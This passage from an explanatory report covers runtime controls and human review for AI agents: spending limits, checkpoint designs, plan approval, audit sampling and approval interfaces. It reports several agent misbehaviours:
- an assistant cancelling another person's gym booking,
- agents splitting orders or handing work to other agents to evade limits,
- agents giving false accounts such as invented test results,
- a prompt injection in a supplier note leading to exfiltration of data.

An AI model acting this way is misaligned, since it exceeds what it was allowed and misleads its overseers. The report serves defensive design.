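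Ruiz can use these numbers to work out the worst case before she signs. The agent can spend at most €60,000 in total. If someone reads the order log every morning, a fault that begins just after one reading can cost at most €10,000 before the next. With only the daily limit, an undetected fault could cost €300,000 over thirty days.

A limit of €10,000 per calendar day would let the agent spend that much just before midnight and the same again soon after, which is why the limit in the table applies to "any 24 hours". The limit also has to cover all agents together, since ten agents with €10,000 each could spend €100,000. And the software has to reserve the money for an order while checking it. Otherwise, if the agents have spent €9,000 and two of them each request €1,000 at the same moment, the software could approve both requests and bring the total to €11,000.

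The rate limit gives a manager time to intervene. At two orders an hour and €2,000 an order, the agent needs at least two hours to spend the day's allowance, so a manager who notices something odd after twenty minutes can still save most of the money.

Whether revocation works depends on when the software checks the agent's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking when the agent calls a tool, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. Suppose the agent gets an eight-hour credential at nine in the morning and Ruiz cancels the envelope at ten. If the software doesn't check again, the agent can keep buying until five.

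Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and said that people should be able to delegate a bounded task to an agent, see what the agent did, intervene while it is working and contest the result afterwards. This requires every consequential action to be traceable to a person and within what that person actually delegated. They found few documented deployments that do all of this reliably from end to end.

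Besanson requires each log entry to list the chain of people and agents behind the action, the agent that planned it, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority in force at that moment, and each limit the software checked, with the result. If the entry contained only "agent ordered boxes, €1,800", Ruiz could not tell whether she had delegated the order or another department's agent had placed it through hers.

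### Keeping the limits outside the agent

An agent can read a limit in its instructions and still exceed it. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes how a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. This moved him from fourth to third, and the assistant could not undo it. Everyone at the gym would presumably have agreed that members may not cancel each other's places, but no software enforced this rule.

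The same commentary cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions over 122 runs. The tests were meant to provoke such behaviour, so the figure does not indicate how often agents act this way in ordinary use.

A designer might try to keep the agent inside its limits by scoring its work and subtracting a large penalty for each violation. Besanson shows why this can fail. Suppose a risky action gains G if it goes well, costs a penalty M if it breaks the rule, and breaks the rule with probability ε (epsilon). A safe action gains nothing. An agent that maximises its expected score takes the risk whenever

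ε < G ÷ (G + M).

An AI system that weighs a €1,000 gain against a €999,000 penalty for breaking a rule will accept any risk of breaking it below 0.1%. If it takes 10,000 actions that each have a 0.05% chance of breaking the rule, it will break it about five times. A bigger penalty lowers the threshold but never to zero. Accepting such a risk may be sensible where the penalty equals the real damage. The argument applies to rules that must hold however profitable it would be to break them, and for those Besanson wants software that refuses any action that would break the rule.

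His design, SARC, places checks at four points around each action. An order for €1,800 worth of boxes would pass through them as follows.

1. The *pre-action gate* runs before the agent's request reaches the purchasing system. It checks the supplier, the bank account, the amount, the running totals and whether the envelope is still in force. Absolute limits belong here because nothing has happened yet.
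2. The *action-time monitor* watches the action as it runs. If the supplier's website adds €300 for delivery at the last step, the order now costs €2,100, and the monitor can abort it before payment.
3. The *post-action auditor* compares the result with the request once the action is complete. It might find that the supplier has confirmed twice as many boxes as the agent ordered. It can't prevent that order, but it can block the next one.
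4. The *escalation router* takes any case that the other three refer to a person, finds the right one, records the answer and returns it to the agent.

If Ruiz edits an order before she approves it, SARC sends the new version back through the gate. The agent must not be able to edit the order after she approves it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance departments that tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that any change voids the approval.

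In Besanson's example, the gate suspends a purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes while a manager decides. That may not be long enough. His simulation assumes that a review takes six minutes on average and, as in his queueing formula, that review times vary widely. On those assumptions, about 19% of reviews would take longer than ten minutes even if a manager could start immediately.

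### The procurement test

Besanson tested the design in a simulation of a purchasing agent that placed 1,000 orders. He ran it with 50 random seeds, each generating a different set of orders. The simulated agent was rewarded for spending as much as possible, so breaking the rules could increase its reward. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, new suppliers needed review, and the design was supposed to slow the agent down once its spending reached €475,000 within 24 hours. The table gives the average results per 1,000 orders.

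| Method | Large orders without approval | Overages of the 24-hour limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's output | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC had 89.5% fewer overages than the general policy engine (98.8 compared with 937.1). But Besanson had given SARC, and not the policy engine, a rule that slows the agent after it crosses the 24-hour limit. He says that a policy engine with the same rule would probably do about as well. The gap is also large partly because of the simulation's set-up. The average order is worth about €10,000, so the agent passes €475,000 after fewer than 50 orders, and nearly every later order counts as an overage unless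 something slows the agent down.

The simulation also showed zero violations for large orders partly because its gate always reads the amount correctly. When Besanson added errors to the checks, some violations got through, in line with the error rate. A real gate may misread a currency or miss a delivery charge.

The simulation draws order amounts at random, so the agent never splits a large order to stay below €50,000. It also never searches for an unguarded tool, and no attacker feeds it false invoices. The test can show that the four checkpoints work as Besanson designed them, but not how often a real agent would get round them or whether the limits would suit a real company. He leaves adversarial tests and trials in a working deployment for later.

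The test does give a useful idea of how much work is left for people. Of every 1,000 orders, the limits authorised in advance cover 840, and the other 160 are referred for review. At six minutes each, those 160 take 16 hours.

That workload depends heavily on where the owner sets the limit. With Besanson's distribution of order sizes, about 27 orders in 1,000 exceed €50,000 and would need a human decision. Halving the limit to €25,000 would raise that number to about 88. Doubling it to €100,000 would reduce the number to 6, but orders up to twice as large could then go through without a human decision.

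### When permitted steps add up

Ruiz's envelope doesn't stop the agent from splitting a large purchase into smaller orders. Suppose the marketing department asks the agent for €9,000 worth of printed boxes for a campaign that nobody has approved. The software refuses the order and tells the agent that it exceeds €2,000. To finish its task, the agent places five orders of €1,800 each over two hours. Every order is below €2,000, the total is below €10,000 and the agent never exceeds two orders an hour, but Ruiz had meant any commitment above €2,000 to come to her.

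She can narrow the gap with another cumulative limit, such as €4,000 per supplier per week. The third order would then fail, after the shop had spent €3,600. But if the agent spread the campaign over several suppliers, the new limit would not stop it.

Limits on totals also don't account for actions that are harmful only after certain others. In the earlier example, an agent that may read customer records, compress files and upload them can publish the customer list without exceeding any limit. To prevent this, the owner needs a rule about the path, meaning the sequence of actions so far.

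Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy propose such rules in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths*. In Besanson's summary of their work, a policy is a fixed function of four inputs:

risk of violation = f(agent, path so far, proposed next action, state of the organisation).

For an upload to an outside address, the function could return a low risk if the agent has read only product descriptions, and a high risk if it has read customer records. If the risk is above a chosen level, the company blocks the upload or refers it to a person. For the boxes, the function could treat orders that serve the same request as one purchase, and refer the second order to Ruiz because the two total €3,600.

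Path rules need more information than simple limits do. The software has to keep a reliable history of what each agent has done, and someone has to decide how much of that history counts. If reading one customer record at nine o'clock blocks every upload until evening, people will soon ask for the rule to be removed. But if the history resets with each new task, an agent can read the records in one task and upload them in the next.

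Limits are even harder to enforce when agents can pass work to each other. Ruiz's agent may spend up to €2,000, but it might hand the job to a payment agent that can pay invoices of up to €50,000. Besanson calls getting round a limit this way "constraint laundering". His remedy is for the second agent to inherit the first one's absolute limits, so the payment agent could pay no more than €2,000 on behalf of Ruiz's agent. If the second agent lacks the information to check a limit, the software around the first agent has to check it before handing over the work. Inheritance only works if the payment software can identify who started the request and enforces the lower limit.

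Surapani and colleagues say the main unresolved gaps in authorisation for AI agents are limits on accumulated effects and enforcement at the moment of action. An owner therefore can't yet count on buying a product that closes these gaps, and should permit few enough actions that someone can think through how they combine.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

In one well-documented case from stock trading, a limit existed but did not block any orders. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the events in its October 2013 order against the firm.

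Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, Knight's staff installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once switched this function on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete, without retesting the function, so it kept sending orders.

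The morning went as follows.

- From 8:01, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- At 9:30 the market opened and the faulty server began to flood it with orders.
- While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then started to run the old function too.
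- After about 45 minutes Knight stopped the orders. From 212 customer orders the software had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left the firm with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, so the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. The firm lost about 7% of their value. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much an enforced cumulative limit might have saved, since an automatic block would also have held up genuine customers' orders.

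In 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset total credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Only authorised people may have access to the trading systems. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

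The rule requires cumulative limits, limits per action, outside enforcement and a named owner, but each broker decides how high the limits are. A limit can therefore pass a superficial inspection and still be far too high to prevent a ruinous loss, so the review matters as much as the software.

### Singapore's safeguards for financial agents

A recent proposal from Singapore applies similar ideas to AI agents in banks. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with financial firms on *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to MAS's announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), agents increasingly act "at speed beyond practical human intervention", so firms need safeguards that keep agents within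 predefined mandates, policies and risk boundaries as they work. SAFR would verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

This approach is meant for agents that can act on their own. Fintech News Singapore gives the examples of starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains the four components. The first confirms that the request comes from a registered agent. The second is a rulebook, which the financial institution compiles from its own policies, regulation, product rules and the customer's instructions. The third compares the action with those rules and selects one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute automatically or observe. The fourth is a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces.

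In SAFR, a "governance envelope" is a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision, rather than a set of limits. Software can compare the amount and recipient in this record with the actual payment. The stated reason is harder to check, because an agent that has misread an invoice can give a mistaken reason without any deception, and the record will look complete.

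SAFR places no obligations on banks. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. MAS reports that firms have applied it to payments, wealth management and customer communication, but the announcement gives no figures on how many harmful actions SAFR stopped or how many good ones it delayed.

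For other industries in Singapore, a framework from IMDA, the government agency for information and media, recommends checkpoints where people must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises organisations to audit regularly whether that oversight still works.

### Conditions the owner did not foresee

An envelope limits the damage from a mistake, but the agent can still make mistakes inside it. Suppose a software fault makes the shop's stock system report every evening that the warehouse has no boxes. Ruiz's suspension rule doesn't apply because the system is still running. The agent orders more boxes every day from approved suppliers, at normal prices and below every limit, and the log records each order as a success. A person approving the orders one by one would probably wonder by the third day where all the boxes were going.

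Ruiz can add a rule for this fault once she has seen it, such as a maximum stock per item, but she can't list every fault in advance. She can catch some of the others with a general rule that suspends ordering when the pattern looks unusual, for example when a week's spending is three times normal. Rules like these will sometimes stop the agent just when the shop urgently needs supplies. If a strike doubles the price of boxes, the 20% price rule halts all ordering, and Ruiz has to go back to approving orders by hand. The shop therefore needs enough people who can still do that work.

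### Limits that go out of date

Even good limits become outdated as prices rise, suppliers change hands, and companies give their agents new tools that the person responsible for the limits never considered. When Pan asked an executive of an international bank whether an agent's mandate could adjust immediately to new circumstances, the executive called the question difficult and said it needed more analysis. Pan observes that agents still act much faster than people change the policies that govern them.

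A system's logs can show that it followed every rule even when some of those rules are outdated. Besanson built a program that compares SARC's logs with its rules, and it found no discrepancies in any of the 50 simulated runs, but this kind of check can't detect an outdated rule. He therefore wants every limit to have an owner, an approval record, a starting date and a history of changes, and he wants lawyers, engineers and people from the business to agree to it.

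Expiry dates force somebody to review each envelope again, but the reviews take time. A company with 40 envelopes that each last 30 days has to renew about two every working day. If each renewal takes half an hour of careful work, that is an hour a day. If the owners are busy, they will renew without reading. The company will then be rubber-stamping whole envelopes instead of single orders, and one careless approval will cover a month of actions. Longer terms for low-risk envelopes would leave more time to review the others.

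### Envelopes that widen unnoticed

The people who set limits are often the ones the limits interrupt. Each time Ruiz has to approve an order for €2,100, she has a reason to raise the limit to €2,500. After a few increases, the limit may allow orders that she would never have accepted at the start.

Many programmers who use coding agents authorise a wide range of actions in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users before it runs a command, but they can avoid these requests by writing allow-rules, which permit certain commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad.

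The broad rules permit more than they appear to. A typical one lets the agent run any program written in Python, a common programming language. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other commands, so the rule permits almost anything the computer's user could do. The user may have meant only to let the agent run its tests. Unlike Ruiz's envelope, such a rule lists permitted actions but sets no limits on totals or rate and has no expiry date.

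Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with allow-rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of people with allow-rules, about 24% of active users had a very broad one. The company says the share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission questions with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the old arrangement worked badly. The figures also measure what users permitted, not how often an agent did harm under a broad rule.

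They are still a warning against letting the person who is interrupted change the limits alone with one click. As with moves to a lower tier, a company can require someone outside the team to agree, and show both people the new worst case in money or data before they do. At renewal, the company can lower limits that are higher than the agent has needed. If the largest order in three months was €1,200, Ruiz can reduce the limit from €2,000 to €1,500 without interrupting anyone.

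Software can also ignore permissions that are too broad. In its new mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, but still applies narrower ones. The broad rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

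## Reviewing decisions in groups

Even a good envelope leaves some decisions to people. In Besanson's simulation, 160 of every 1,000 orders went to a manager for a separate decision. A manager spends part of the time on each decision learning the context, such as which project an order belongs to and how much money is left for it. A manager who reviews ten related orders together has to learn this only once.

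An organisation can group decisions in three ways. It can collect similar requests and show them to a reviewer together, have someone approve a whole plan before the agent starts, or let actions go ahead and audit a sample afterwards.

Grouping can also reveal problems that aren't visible in a single request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside accountant. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the accountant. The request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send files and the accountant is an approved recipient, but the prompt doesn't show the earlier step in which the agent copied the raw rows.

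Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Most of the unsafe ones were of this cumulative kind. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Others also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 32.5%, but their median decision took 39 seconds, compared with 16 for those who saw only the description. If each decision needs that much reading, it makes sense to review several together so that they can share the reading.

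### How much one approval covers

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) analysed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products prompt a person for approval while the agent works. Their designs differ in what the person approves, how far the approval extends, when the prompt appears, which answers the person can give, how the product limits the number of prompts, and how much it shows the person.

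| What the person approves | Examples | What one "yes" covers |
|---|---|---|
| A single command or call | Claude Code, Manus | That command |
| A batch of related operations | IsolateGPT, a research design | Every operation in the batch |
| A plan | ACE, a research design; Devin, a commercial coding agent | All the steps in the plan |
| A change to files, with the edits marked | Claude Code, Devin | The edits on display |
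| A wider permission | Gemini CLI, Codex | Later actions inside the new boundary |

An approval can cover many more actions than the person sees. For example, a prompt may show one command next to an "always allow" button, and clicking that button also approves later commands of the same kind.

Most of the fifteen products have approval prompts for single commands or calls, and Wang and colleagues found that these prompts tend to show the least information. Prompts for plans and marked-up edits show more, but fewer products have them. Users don't necessarily review every step anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 30.8% said they review an agent's changes step by step.

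### Collecting similar requests

Suppose a reviewer needs s minutes to grasp the context and r minutes to judge each item. Ten separate reviews take 10 × (s + r) minutes, while a group of ten takes s + 10r. In general the comparison is

n × (s + r) against s + n × r.

With s = 3, r = 0.5 and n = 10, the group takes 8 minutes instead of 35.

At 80 requests an hour, reviewing each request separately would take 280 minutes of work every hour, which would keep five people busy 93% of the time. Reviewing them in groups of ten would take only 64 minutes, so two people could do the work and be busy 53% of the time. Grouping saves labour but does not speed up decisions. Under the queueing assumptions used earlier, five people reviewing requests one at a time would decide each in about 12 minutes on average, including the wait, while two people reviewing groups would take up to 15 minutes.

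Some of that time passes before anyone starts reading, while the group fills up. At 80 requests an hour, a new one arrives every 45 seconds on average. The first request in a group of ten waits for nine more and the last waits for none, so the average wait is 4.5 × 45 seconds, or about 3.4 minutes. At 8 requests an hour, the average would be 34 minutes, and the first request would wait over an hour. A company can limit the wait by closing each group after, say, five minutes, even if it isn't full. On a quiet day most groups would then contain a single request and save nothing, but the reviewers would have time to handle requests one by one.

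Very large groups aren't worth the wait. Increasing the group from ten items to twenty reduces the time per item from 48 seconds to 39, but doubles the average wait for the group to fill. The time per item can't fall below r however large the group is, at least if the reviewer really looks at each item.

The formula also assumes that all ten items share one context. If they come from four different projects, the reviewer must learn four contexts, and reviewing the group takes 4 × 3 + 10 × 0.5, or 17 minutes. Grouping saves less time when the items have less in common.

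Reviewers can spot duplicates and odd ones out more easily when they see similar requests side by side. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent split a €9,000 order for boxes into five orders of €1,800. Each order looks ordinary on its own, but even a hurried reviewer who saw them all on one screen would probably ask why there are five. A sixth order would be harder to notice if it fell into the next group.

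Grouping requests by type also separates the steps of a task. If an agent reads customer records, compresses them and uploads the file, the three requests could end up in three different groups, each full of harmless requests of the same type. To notice the sequence, the reviewer needs the requests grouped by task, but that makes it harder to compare requests of the same type. A company might group routine purchases by type and anything that moves sensitive data by task.

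A reviewer who approves requests in groups of ten can let one bad request through with nine good ones. If 1% of requests are wrong, about 10% of these groups contain at least one error. An "approve all" button makes it easy to judge the group by its first few items. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers some evidence that reviewers would do this. Participants were more likely to catch a hidden fault in an agent's work straight after a failure they could see. When one correct task came in between, they dealt with the hidden fault in only 1 of 11 cases. Those 11 cases came from only six people, who judged whole tasks rather than items on a list, so the finding is only suggestive. But if one good result is enough to make people less careful, they are likely to miss a bad item that follows nine good ones.

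Missed errors matter more when the stakes are higher. If grouping ten requests saves 27 minutes of review and reviewers' time costs $1.50 a minute, the saving is about $40. If 1% of requests are wrong and each error costs $10,000, the expected loss per group is $1,000 before review, so a drop of just over 4 percentage points in the share of errors that reviewers catch would cancel the saving. If each error costs $500, the expected loss is only $50, and grouping would save money even if reviewers caught far fewer errors. This comparison assumes that reviewers could otherwise check every request properly, which an overloaded team can't.

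Grouping might even help reviewers catch more problems, because it interrupts them less often. As in the tier example, extra requests can do more harm than good, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same result with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. But the model involves no human reviewers, so it can't show whether ten requests in one list tire people as much as ten separate prompts.

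A group should contain only requests that share a purpose, a tool and a tier. The reviewer should be able to refuse one request and approve the rest, because otherwise each refusal delays the good requests too, and reviewers will learn to avoid refusing. Software should form the groups by fixed rules, since an agent that formed its own could hide a bad request among good ones, either by accident or because of planted instructions. Any request that stands out, such as one with a new recipient or an unusually large amount, should be reviewed separately.

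### Approving a plan before it runs

A plan shows what the agent's steps will lead to. In the customer records example, a person would see all three steps together and could stop the work before it begins. The person can also object to a step that is harmless but pointless, or notice that one is missing. Reviewing a plan saves time for the same reason as reviewing a group of requests, because the reviewer has only one context to understand.

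The plan leaves out anything the agent will only learn along the way. In the invoice example, the plan would be to add up the invoices and send the totals to the accountant. Nobody would object to that, and at that point the agent would not yet have read the supplier's note.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users look harder at plans than at permission requests, which may well be true, but the figures don't prove it.

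Plans may deserve rejection more often than commands. If 49% of plans and 4% of commands were unwanted, a user who checked both equally carefully, rejecting 80% of the unwanted ones and approving everything else, would reject about 39% of plans and 3% of commands. These shares of unwanted plans and commands are plausible because most commands are routine, while a plan can be wrong in many ways, or safe but not how the user would do the task.

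Rejecting a plan can also be part of drafting it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes "co-planning", where people and agents develop a plan through repeated prompting. A developer who sends back two drafts and accepts the third has rejected two plans out of three without preventing any harm. Researchers would have to plant dangerous plans to find out whether people catch them. Anthropic's controlled study of approvers planted dangerous commands instead.

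Experiments comparing the two kinds of oversight only modestly support plan approval. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither. The table shows how often the task was done correctly, on average and for three of the tasks.

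| What people could change | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Trip to Japan | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 6% | 95% |
| Steps only | 53% | 0% | 23% | 89% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 3% | 75% |
| Plan and steps | 56% | 13% | 22% | 82% |

The overall differences are too small to be reliable, but the individual tasks show what effects each kind of involvement can have. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent left one out. A few of the people who could edit the plan got this right, and nobody else did. In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking the steps helped with this, but editing the plan did not. In the alarm task, the plan was correct, and people made it worse by editing it.

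People were also poor at telling good plans from bad. Three of the six plans had flaws, and 79% to 97% of the participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and today's agents make different mistakes. But better models also write more convincing plans, which could make flaws harder to see.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to stop such actions as much once they were visible. Planning seems to prevent some problematic actions, but a company still needs another way to deal with the rest.

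There is also some evidence that people block less overreach when they decide early. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules for an agent beforehand with people who approved its actions one by one. Among the first 94 participants analysed, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), but only 16 of the 94 wrote rules. Approving a plan for one task may lose less protection, because a plan is more specific than a rule.

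### When the plan changes

Agents rarely know everything they need at the start. Wang and colleagues point out that new sub-goals turn up during the work, circumstances change, and the agent has to replan. Suppose each step of a twelve-step plan has a 5% chance of forcing a change. About 54% of runs (0.95¹²) would follow the plan the person approved, and in the other 46% the agent would do at least one thing nobody had agreed to.

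Some of these changes are trivial, such as trying again after a website fails to load. Others matter a lot, but the user is never told about them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that agents made during long tasks without telling anyone. Such a test is useful only if plans leave some of these choices to the agent.

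Approval of a plan should cover only a narrow set of actions and expire when the task ends. The plan has to name the tools, files, recipients and maximum cost, and software outside the agent compares every action with it. If the plan doesn't cover an action, the agent stops and the person sees what has changed.

If the plan is reasonably stable, the agent will rarely need to ask for approval again. With a 5% chance of a change at each of twelve steps, it would ask about 0.6 extra questions per run on average, compared with twelve if it asked about every step. If it asks much more often than expected, the plan was probably too vague or the task too uncertain for plan approval.

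Comparing actions with a plan doesn't work if the plan is vague. "Clean up the database" covers almost anything, so almost no action falls outside it. Even a step that looks precise can be as broad as the Python rules that some Claude Code users write. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, which could contain any code.

In the invoice example, even a precise plan might fail, because the agent sends a file to the right person at the right time and only the contents are wrong. This is a reason to keep separate approval for steps that can't be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a similar combination of a plan preview, a further question when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope, and checks afterwards for low-risk steps.

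### Auditing a sample afterwards

An auditor of the invoice task can open report.csv and see the raw rows. Auditors work with finished results, so they can check what the agent did rather than what it proposed. They can also take their time, because no tasks are held up while they review. But by then the file has already left the company, and they will find out only if their sample includes the task.

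If a share q of all actions is faulty and auditors check n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one fault is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 2%, a sample of 18 actions has about a 30% chance of revealing at least one fault, and a sample of 144 has about a 95% chance. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total and that auditors recognise every fault in it. If they recognise only a share d, then q × d replaces q. The table uses q = 2% and 3.5 minutes per action.

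| Actions checked | Working time | Chance of finding a fault | Chance if auditors miss half | Highest fault rate a clean sample leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 hour | 30% | 17% | 15% |
| 50 | 3 hours | 64% | 39% | 6% |
| 144 | 8.4 hours | 95% | 76% | 2% |
| 300 | 17.5 hours | 99.8% | 95% | 1% |

The last column shows how high the fault rate could be when auditors have found nothing wrong. It gives the rate at which a sample of that size would still come out clean one time in twenty, if auditors recognised every fault. After 18 clean checks, up to 15% of the agent's actions could plausibly be faulty, so a clean result from a weekly hour of auditing is only weak evidence that faults are rare.

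Auditors probably miss faults and may not know it. According to Hossain and colleagues, earlier research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a display that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster also gave them false confidence. A company can estimate d by adding known errors to the sample and counting how many the auditors report.

The sample also has to be random. If auditors check 144 actions in a row from Monday morning, they will miss a fault that begins on Tuesday. Even a random sample can easily miss rare but serious faults. If one action in a thousand is faulty, a sample of 144 has only a 13% chance of containing one. It makes sense to check every action in the small group where a fault would do serious harm and sample the rest.

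A small sample also misses most of the faults. If 2% of an agent's 5,000 weekly actions are faulty, a sample of 144 will contain about three of the 100 faults. The audit is worthwhile if those three help someone find the cause, search the records for similar cases and correct the envelope. Auditing a few actions every day, instead of 144 every Friday, gives a new fault less time to do damage.

When the actions can wait, people can check the sample before anything takes effect. Suppose a shop's agent has drafted 5,000 messages to customers about a change in delivery charges. The drafts share one context, so a person who spends 3 minutes on the context and half a minute on each message can check 144 in 75 minutes. If all 144 are good, there could still be around 100 bad messages among the 5,000. The shop could accept that risk if the worst mistake is a misspelt name, but if a bad message could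 reveal another customer's address, someone or something has to check all 5,000.

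## Tools that help a person judge quickly

People can judge a request only by what they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or had a flaw that would let them do so. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports belong to both groups.

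Public complaints can't show how often agents do damage. The study also traces more of the reports to the AI model (168) and to the software around it (218) than to human review. But a better screen might have prevented some of the 31 cases with uninformative prompts. In one, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex asked permission to run a script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. The user had to decode the script to learn that it would change only that word.

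### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the shop's agent is about to remove duplicate customers from the database. A typical prompt would only show "Run clean_customers.py?" A better one would include the answers to six questions.

| Question | What the screen could show |
|---|---|
| What will the action do? | Delete 412 customer records and change 96 |
| What does it touch? | The live customer database, and the mailing list that draws on it |
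| What has already happened? | At 10:14 the agent listed the duplicates by comparing names |
| Which rule applies? | The manager's instruction was "Merge duplicates, but don't lose any customers"; deleting more than 100 records needs approval |
| How uncertain is the system? | 371 of the 412 records match another record on name and email, and 41 on name only |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, in about 20 minutes, until tonight's backup replaces the current one |

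With this, a reviewer could see within seconds that 41 of the "duplicates" may be different people who share a name.

The facts should come from software that observes the agent, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In 68% of the file incidents where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. Something had gone wrong in all these cases, but that is when a reviewer most needs an accurate account.

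### Previews of effects

The surest way to find out what a command will do is to run it where it can't do harm. The same study presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps the changes from an agent's commands in a separate store, away from the real files. After each command, it lists every file that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed. The agent can go back to an earlier state and try something else. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files, which the agent can't do by itself.

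The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. After seeing the list of changes, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted it in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent treated this as a normal part of the job. A user could still have rejected the change, but the test included no human reviewers, so it can't show how many would have.

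YoloFS also interrupted users less. On 112 simple file tasks, it showed 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, because it required approval only for files outside the project.

Previews work well for files because a computer can hold back an agent's changes until the user approves them. An agent can't preview the effects of an email without sending it. Nobody can undo an agent's access to a password once it has read it, so YoloFS has to ask for permission before the agent opens a sensitive file.

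### The same facts in a different order

A reviewer can know exactly what an action will do and still not see what is wrong with it, as with an agent's request to send a file of raw invoice rows to an approved accountant. Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting such requests to 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty people used each interface, and each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960.

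The *short prompt* briefly described the action. The *detailed prompt* added the exact tool, file and recipient. The *log* added the user's original instructions and every earlier step, in chronological order.

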